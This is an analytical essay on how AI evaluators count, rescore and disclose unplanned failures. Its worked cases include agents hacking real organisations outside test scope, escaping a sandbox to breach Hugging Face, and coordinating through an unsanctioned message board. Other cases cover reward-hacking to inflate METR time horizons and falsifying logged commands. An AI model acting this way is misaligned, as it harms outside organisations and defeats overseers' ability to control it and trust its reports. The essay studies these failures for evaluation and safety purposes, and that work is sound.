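| 1 in a million | 0.02% | 1% | About 3 million | 10 |

A developer could run 10,000 tests with only a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure, then receive ten reports of it on the first day after release.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests. A typical test records only whether each query produced a bad output. They instead measured the probability that a query would do so, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries looks harmless in most single-try tests, but it still adds to the total risk. For n queries with different probabilities, the chance of at least one bad output is

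1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Much of this risk often comes from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues studied how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. Extending the line let them estimate the probability for queries rarer than any in the test, such as the worst query in 100,000 from a test of 1,000.

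They tried this on requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because a developer may conclude from them that a model is safe to release.

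The largest deployments in these experiments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test, and the queries came from the same source in both, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. Unplanned failures also pose a more basic problem, because nobody can measure the probability of a behaviour without first defining it. The coding team could use the method for deletions, by running each task many times to find the riskiest ones, but not for kinds of failure it hasn't noticed yet.

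### Fixing the definition and measuring again

Once the team has seen a deletion, it can write a definition and measure the rate on fresh runs. Before measuring, the team should decide how the definition treats awkward cases, such as a folder that the agent deletes and then restores. It should also choose the tasks, the number of runs and the method of checking. Stored transcripts from other tests can count as fresh if nobody used them to write the definition, and reusing them may save a lot of money.

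The apparent rate is a poor guide to how many runs the team needs. If the team assumes the true rate is 0.5%, the rule of three gives 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another deletion. But if the true rate is 0.05%, 600 runs have only a 26% chance of producing one.

After 600 clean runs, the team can say that the rate on these tasks is probably below 0.5%, but not that the original deletion was a fluke or that the agent has stopped deleting folders. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within about half its value would take around 32,000 runs, enough to expect 16 deletions. Many teams can't do that many runs, and an upper bound is a respectable result.

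The team should report the fresh runs separately from the original 200. Pooling the two sets gives one deletion in 800, or 0.125%, and brings back some of the bias the fresh runs were meant to remove.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* in August 2026. The report describes an unplanned failure with an unusually clear denominator. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

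AISI had not designed the runs to look for this behaviour. It was using seven models to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for testing hacking skills, with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July 2026, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI says it had not anticipated agents using their internet access against real people.

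AISI already knew that agents sometimes broke the rules, having reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations a week before the discovery. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counted it as cheating when a model pursued its goal by breaking an explicit rule or going beyond the permitted scope. It found such attempts in 12.6% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These rates are not comparable with the figures from the incident, which cover only the actions that AISI judged to go beyond that test's scope.

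The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, so 8.2% of runs were affected. Dividing 19 by 122 gives a rate of 15.6 actions per 100 runs, which is not the percentage of runs that failed. CONSORT 2025 includes the same distinction, between events and participants, in its guidance for trial authors.

The 95% intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method when failures are few:

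(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5, another Anthropic model.

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs affected | Share of runs affected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
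| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends heavily on how many runs happened to use Mythos 5, so the rates for individual models are more useful.

All these intervals assume the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left accounts and files on the internet that later agents found and used, and AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. If 122 related runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

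The failure may also have affected the number of runs, because AISI rightly stopped all related evaluations when it discovered the incident. AISI also chose to report on this evaluation because something went wrong in it, so we can infer little from the 8.2% about its evaluations in general. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could eventually provide a broader denominator.

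Faults in the test also make the rate harder to interpret. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several out-of-scope systems but did not tell the agents how they could use the open internet. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

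### AISI's planned test of the same behaviour

In September 2026, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, a test of whether models would attempt attacks like the most serious one in July. The test used simulated scenarios, so the agents could not reach real systems. Most scenarios began with a compaction message, a summary that replaces the earlier part of a long task when the whole task no longer fits in the model's memory. Such messages had played a part in the July incident.

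GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

The behaviour was first found by accident, but AISI then looked for it deliberately and counted it in new runs, so these rates don't have the bias of a first sighting. AISI described information from earlier incidents as a valuable tool for assessing models, but said that finding failures no earlier model had shown remains an open problem.

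The choice of scenarios can still reintroduce selection bias. The paper distinguishes scenarios connected with early testing of Astra from 90 others, which AISI used to measure behaviour across the full range. If testers pick scenarios because one model has already misbehaved in them, that model's rate will be too high and the comparison with other models will be unfair. Help Net Security does not specify which scenarios produced the 29.2%. The figure could not have come from a single run on each of the 90, since 26 out of 90 is 28.9% and 27 out of 90 is 30%.

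The gap between Astra and Sol is probably not due to chance. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with that few runs, the intervals would not overlap (18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol), assuming the runs were independent.

The meaning of "unsanctioned" is more debatable. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. If that reply counts as approval, Astra's figure should be lower, but not those of the other two models, which never asked. Unclear instructions can't explain every attack, because Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. AISI considers simulation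 awareness the main limitation, because a model that notices it is in a simulation may behave differently.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up to the July incident, gives a separate rate for each stage of an attack. The first two stages have no effects outside the test, and readers can see how much the rate depends on which stage they start counting from. Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the transcript length limit, so its rates might have been higher in longer tests. A run that ends too soon belongs in the denominator only for the stages it had time to reach.

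Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions most often in these simulations, as it had in July. Most of the other models sometimes took them too, whereas in July five of the seven models had taken none in a combined 44 runs. The tests were different, and the models may have been as well, but those 44 runs could not have ruled out the behaviour anyway.

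## When an unplanned failure changes the planned result

The coding team's repair score depends only on whether the software's own tests pass, so the deleted folder doesn't affect it. But if the agent had passed some of those tests by editing them, the team could no longer trust the score as a measure of repairs.

To find out how serious the problem is, the team can recalculate the planned score with the behaviour scored differently, or with the faulty tasks removed, and see how much it changes. Suppose the agent passed 120 of its 200 runs, a score of 60%. Counting the run with the deleted folder as a failure would lower the score to 59.5%, which would rarely change a conclusion.

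Now suppose that the agent had edited the tests in 15 of those 120 passes. With s honest passes, c passes obtained by cheating and n runs, the team could calculate the score in three ways:

- s ÷ n, or 52.5%, if cheating counts as failure
- s ÷ (n − c), or 56.8%, if the team discards the cheating runs
- (s + c) ÷ n, or 60%, if cheating counts as success

If the previous agent scored 55% without cheating, the new agent is worse when cheating counts as failure and better otherwise.

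For a simple success rate, these figures can't differ by more than the share of runs affected, here 7.5 percentage points. They often differ by less than the ordinary uncertainty in the score. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a results page for research-level mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, solving nine of 48 problems. Connection errors kept it from finishing three of the other problems, which Epoch AI marked wrong. Discarding those three would give 20%, and counting them as right would give 25%, about one standard error above the reported score.

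### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Other measures, such as the time horizon, can change much more. METR, a nonprofit research group, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It describes an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the time they take a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent may take much more or less time than the expert, as eWeek notes in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

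To estimate the horizon, the researchers timed people on a set of tasks, ran the agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

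| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. When cheating counts as failure, Sol fails enough of the long tasks that its success curve falls to 50% at 11.3 hours. When cheating counts as success, Sol passes so many of them that the estimate depends on extending the curve far beyond the longest task to reach 50%.

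Small differences in the curve's slope then have a large effect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks, the longest in the test. Its horizon would be 32 hours if β is 1 and 128 hours if β is 0.5.

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. The 71-hour estimate also assumes that the discarded runs would have gone like the remaining ones if Sol had not cheated. If Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimate is too high.

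Counting every attempt in which Sol cheated as a failure probably understates its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting them all as successes probably overstates it. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't include this uncertainty, because it assumes the standard rule. A reader who saw only that interval would wrongly think that 71 hours was very unlikely.

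### What METR had fixed beforehand

METR's standard rule already counted cheating as failure, and METR knew that models sometimes cheated on its tasks, having published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* a year earlier, in June 2025. Sol's cheating was therefore a known kind of failure, but the result depended on it to a surprising extent.

Results for the earlier GPT-5.4 may also have been a warning in April 2026. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article, reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it counted as success. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed the result by a factor of 2.3. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models.

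METR could have published 11.3 hours as the planned result, but it said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. All three depend on which attempts METR detected as cheating. An undetected cheat counts as a success even under the standard rule, so a model that learned to hide its cheating could get a longer time horizon without becoming more capable. The wording of the prompts and tasks may also have affected how often Sol cheated.

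METR judged the danger using evidence from outside its planned measurement, including other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. This is reasonable, but it depends partly on figures from the company whose model was being judged. A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, although OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on non-public information.

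### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Faults in the test can also make a planned score inaccurate, even if the model does nothing wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed those in which they found faults.

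By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
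- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description had not asked for. One covered three separate bugs when the description mentioned only one.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and nobody knows how many of the 362 problems outside the audit are faulty. An audit of difficult problems is also likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because models pass those tests easily.

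Removing the faulty problems would not be enough to correct the scores, because models had also seen some of the problems and answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model used release notes to identify a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not clearly specify.

Suppose a model solved 400 of the 500 problems, a score of 80%. If it solved none of the 82 faulty ones, removing them would raise its score to 95.7% (400 ÷ 418). If it solved 31 of the faulty ones from memory, its score would rise only to 88.3% (369 ÷ 418). Even that score could be too high, since the model might have remembered answers to sound problems too.

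OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. It did not try to calculate corrected scores for earlier models. The news site NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later also found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems.

### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark and kept using it. The benchmark originally had 350 very difficult mathematics problems, 50 of them in Tier 4, the hardest group. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

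Epoch AI first made a small correction in January 2026, after finding faults that affected two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one problem was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI reran it, but only on models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. This limit saved money and probably changed little, since weaker models were unlikely to solve the problem, but it meant only the stronger models could gain. Epoch AI recorded the change with a date and a new version number.

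On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores. Benchmark users therefore knew about the problem a month before they had corrected scores.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published on 12 June, gives a higher final count of 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's announcement of the new version in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. The ranking of the models stayed similar, but all scores rose.

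Correcting wrong answers in the key will usually raise scores, even if whoever corrects them has no interest in higher scores. When the key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, and a model that makes a mistake is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer as the key.

Epoch AI kept the old scores online on a page labelled "old" and linked to it from the new one. It first added new scores for only a selection of notable models, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements.

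The corrections make it difficult to compare scores over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on the old version, but the gap reflects both progress by the models and corrections to the test. Epoch AI wrote that version 2 "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities", although the correction alone would have raised scores. To separate the two effects, a reader needs both models' scores on the same version.

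### The trial rule on changed outcomes

Clinical trials have had a rule for such changes since 2010. Item 6b of that year's CONSORT checklist requires authors to report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". According to the *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, the item was added in response to evidence of outcome switching. Junqueira and colleagues kept it unchanged in their guidance on harms.

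Item 10 of the 2025 checklist covers the same topic. The EQUATOR Network's *10. Changes to trial protocol* also calls for authors to report when they made each change, as PRISMA does for systematic reviews.

According to the trial guidance in *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, changes to an outcome may include changes to how researchers assess or measure it. By that standard, a developer who corrects a benchmark's answer key or adds a rule about cheating should report the change, even if the benchmark keeps its name and tasks.

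The EQUATOR Network gives an example of a justified change to a trial's main outcome, which was originally death from any cause. The monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to give a clear answer. The steering committee kept that outcome and added a second main outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart and circulatory problems. The board had noticed the problem during a masked analysis, so the reason for the change did not depend on which treatment was doing better.

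AI evaluators can rarely claim this, because they usually notice a fault after seeing the scores. They can still hide the models' names and results from the people who decide whether a problem is faulty.

Before item 6b existed, unreported changes to trial outcomes were common. The EQUATOR Network cites a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% had changed, introduced or omitted at least one main outcome. In a second group of 48 trials, main outcomes differed from the protocol in 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change.

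### Keeping the planned score or replacing it

The best reason to keep the planned score as the headline is that the evaluators chose the scoring rule before they knew which model it would favour. People are also more likely to look for faults after a disappointing result. If a developer audits only its model's failures, the final score may be too high even if every correction is right, because nobody looked for undeserved passes. Keeping the original rule also allows comparison with older models. A replacement can have serious faults too, as SWE-bench Pro shows.

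On the other hand, correcting a mistake in the answer key is consistent with a plan to count correct answers. The corrected FrontierMath score is closer to what Epoch AI meant to measure than the original score was. A headline figure that its publisher knows is wrong will also mislead people, even if the correction appears further down.

The choice should depend on whether people who had not seen the scores would agree on the correction. Mathematicians can check an answer without knowing which model gave it, so a corrected answer key should normally replace the old one. But the right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who wants an agent to work within its instructions, for example, has good reason to count cheating as failure. For cheating, the headline result should therefore still use the planned rule, with results under the alternative rules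 beside it, unless the results differ so much that no single figure is useful.

Counting cheating as failure lowers a model's measured capability, so the rule is strict when a developer is advertising a product but lenient when an evaluator is measuring danger. It gave Sol the shortest, and therefore most reassuring, of the three time horizons. If a safety decision depends on a capability staying below a limit, evaluators should also check whether the highest plausible estimate would exceed that limit. They also should not treat the lack of a reliable score as a pass, because a model could then avoid a restriction by cheating too much for anyone to measure its capability.

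### Publishing both figures

When evaluators publish both the old and new figures, with the reason for the change and its date, readers can see how much the change matters. Anyone who prefers the original rule can still use the old figures, and the date shows whether the evaluators had already seen the results. Publishing both sets also makes it harder for a developer to quietly drop an unwelcome score.

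Publishing several estimates doesn't tell readers which one to believe. METR published all three of its estimates with an explanation, but people can still quote only 11.3 hours to make Sol look weak, or only 270 hours to make it look powerful. An evaluator can also try several new rules and publish only the one it likes. Even if it explains why it chose that rule, readers won't know it tried others.

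Anyone who rescores an evaluation after seeing the results can reduce these problems by following a few rules:

1. Check some passes as well as failures, and say how the items were chosen.
2. Apply the correction to every model in the comparison, or name the models left out.
3. Keep the old scores available under their own version number.
4. Report every scoring rule tried, including those that made little difference.
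5. Give the size of the change for each model, with the reason and the date.

Rescoring every model can be expensive, and some older models may no longer be available. Rescoring a few models of different strengths on the original and corrected versions still shows roughly how much of a later rise in scores comes from the correction.

The evaluation plan can also specify in advance when a planned score should no longer be the headline result. For example, METR could decide to publish no single time-horizon figure if counting cheating as success rather than failure changes the estimate by more than a factor of two, its usual margin of error. If Smith's figures are right, the change for GPT-5.4 would already have exceeded that limit in April, two months before METR published its results for Sol.

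## How quickly developers disclosed unplanned failures in 2026

Labelling an unplanned failure correctly, giving its denominator and rescoring the evaluation help other people only if the developer publishes the results. People who trust developers to publish see less need for legal deadlines than people who think companies admit a failure only after someone else has found it. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during several evaluations, and how long developers took to disclose these break-ins is some evidence of which group is right.

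### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had noticed the intrusion earlier that week, using AI tools that sort security alerts. It didn't know which model the agents used, but suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens, which was useful advice regardless of who was responsible.

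Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The tests ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

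The agents broke out of the sandbox and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

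Although both the evaluation and the failure involved hacking, the evaluation was designed to measure whether agents could exploit the software assigned to them, not whether they would attack anyone else.

OpenAI was slow to connect the attack with its own agents. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

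The activity that set off the 19 July alert was not part of the Hugging Face attack. So OpenAI traced the attack a week after it ended, and only because agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems.

### Warnings in May and June

An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company's agents installed software from an internal package server, and on 12 May one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, although they were supposed to be working separately. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet without permission. The team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

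On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent's scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff said the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use took the server down, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and reported a vulnerability to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents regained internet access early on 8 July.

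According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand the significance of the message board. Other staff had seen it in May and June, so part of the problem was that the information did not reach the right people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

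These signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. As with the testers' vague doubts about GPT-4o, it matters how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The 27 June decision is harder to excuse, because by then the responders knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them.

Nobody outside OpenAI could act on this. On 26 May, agents had also created a repository on Hugging Face using access tokens that users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but an early warning would have given Hugging Face a reason to look for exposed tokens, which the agents used again in July. The team that noticed the internet access in May might not have known about the tokens.

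### Anthropic's search through old evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after reading OpenAI's announcement. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review looked for models that had reached the internet from test environments.

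The State of AI reports that the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and that two of the organisations had not noticed anything. Anthropic had therefore held the earliest evidence for about three months, in transcripts it had not searched for this kind of failure.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out of a sandbox to get online. The misconfiguration explains only how they reached the internet, and entering the organisations' systems was a separate failure by the models.

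Anthropic took the question for this systematic review from another company's incident. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often Claude would do such a thing, because most of the runs may have had no working route to the internet. Those runs are relevant only to estimating how often the whole testing system failed.

### The dates compared

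The table includes two OpenAI failures from before the attack on Hugging Face and one from after it. It also includes a case in which an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a test from May that Google confirmed in September. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Case | Date of event | Date noticed | Who noticed | Affected party told | Made public | Was the evaluation looking for it? |
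|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | Late May | An internal OpenAI team | — | 5 August | No |
| OpenAI agents take over a package server | From 26 June | 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring and responders | JFrog, on 6 July | By 26 August | No |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 13 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Found the attack itself; learned the source on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | No |
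| OpenAI agents take over an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI was the affected party | 5 August | No |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | Anthropic | — | 30 July | No, but the later review was |
| Google's test | May | — | — | — | September | — |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | — | 10 September | — | — |

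On 5 August, OpenAI described the earlier and later break-ins in a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference (Fortune, 2026). The full technical report followed three weeks later.

| Interval | Delay |
|---|---|
| First entry into Hugging Face's systems to Hugging Face's announcement | 5 days |
| First entry into Hugging Face's systems to OpenAI tracing the attack | 9 days |
| OpenAI tracing the attack to its announcement | 1 day |
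| OpenAI's announcement to its technical report | 36 days |
| First unauthorised internet access in May to OpenAI's public account | 71 days |
| Earliest Anthropic incident to Anthropic's disclosure | 91 to 120 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal to the Australian government hearing of it | 84 days |
| Google's test to its confirmation | 93 to 152 days |

The ranges cover every possible day in the months concerned. For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on its own runs seven days after its first alert.

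Most of the delay in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases came before the developer understood what had happened. OpenAI announced what it had found a day after tracing the attack, and Anthropic completed its review and published within nine days of that announcement. The 84-day delay in the Medicare case was mostly a failure of monitoring if whoever ran the agent discovered the access in September. If they knew in June, they left the government uninformed for almost 12 weeks.

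These dates can't be used to calculate a disclosure rate, because the total number of failures is unknown. The seven public cases could be all of them or only a tenth. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, but that figure doesn't show how many were as serious as these seven or how many the companies had already made public.

The delays in the table are also biased downwards, because it includes only incidents that someone has disclosed. If a developer takes 200 days to reveal a failure from August 2026, it will not appear until 2027. A harmless failure inside a sandbox may never appear, because there is no victim to notice it.

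### What the investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, with about 700 of the agents joining the attack.

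For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could use these to learn how the attack worked, but not to reliably describe how most agents behaved. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, with some overlap, chosen by whether an agent had used the main message board. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They expanded and revised their findings after each return visit.

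METR puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of them used the message board. The exact share is unknown, and it would not apply to other evaluations because the agents influenced one another.

The wider evidence also changed the explanation of the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI had said its models were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that the models seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved the models' scores. OpenAI's first announcement correctly identified who had attacked Hugging Face, the most urgent fact, but gave an incomplete account of why.

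Part of the cause was a fault in the evaluation. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR thinks that most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given an impossible task by mistake. A faulty task doesn't make it acceptable to attack another company, and METR quotes agents that recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

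The investigators could not establish whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The seven questions that OpenAI and METR had agreed on did not cover these issues. They also left out whether OpenAI's remedies would work and how it had handled the warnings, so the account of May and June relies on OpenAI's own statements. The investigators also could not run new tests on the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

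Their independence had limits too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says the text notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions but admits that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

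The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A model from another developer might have been less inclined to do this. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified some recorded commands in about 7% of them, though the investigators found only small experiments.

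Anthropic's disclosure relies on its own reading of its transcripts. The transcripts can show what a model sent to another organisation's system and what came back, but they are weaker evidence of the effects inside that system. The organisation's records would normally help, but events are harder to reconstruct from them if nobody noticed an intrusion at the time. Anthropic presented the disclosure as its current understanding and promised to correct it if details changed.

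### Changes to later evaluations

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model five days later. It has since barred high-risk evaluations from direct or indirect internet access, apart from a controlled store of cached pages, and requires untrusted code to run in more isolated virtual machines.

OpenAI has also changed its rule for stopping an evaluation. On 27 June, responders let a run continue after finding out what the agents were doing. For the most serious alerts, they should now pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI's monitoring, which previously concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents, now covers the reasoning and actions of models during training and evaluation.

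OpenAI also built an evaluation for the unplanned failure, which measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product. The result is encouraging for customers, but it is weaker evidence about research models, which OpenAI had been testing without those protections. The reduction is also hard to interpret without the original rate.

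According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its detection of these behaviours after studying the incident, and catching a known failure in old transcripts is easier than catching a new one. OpenAI plans audits to look for kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests miss, which would be a better safeguard against unexpected failures.

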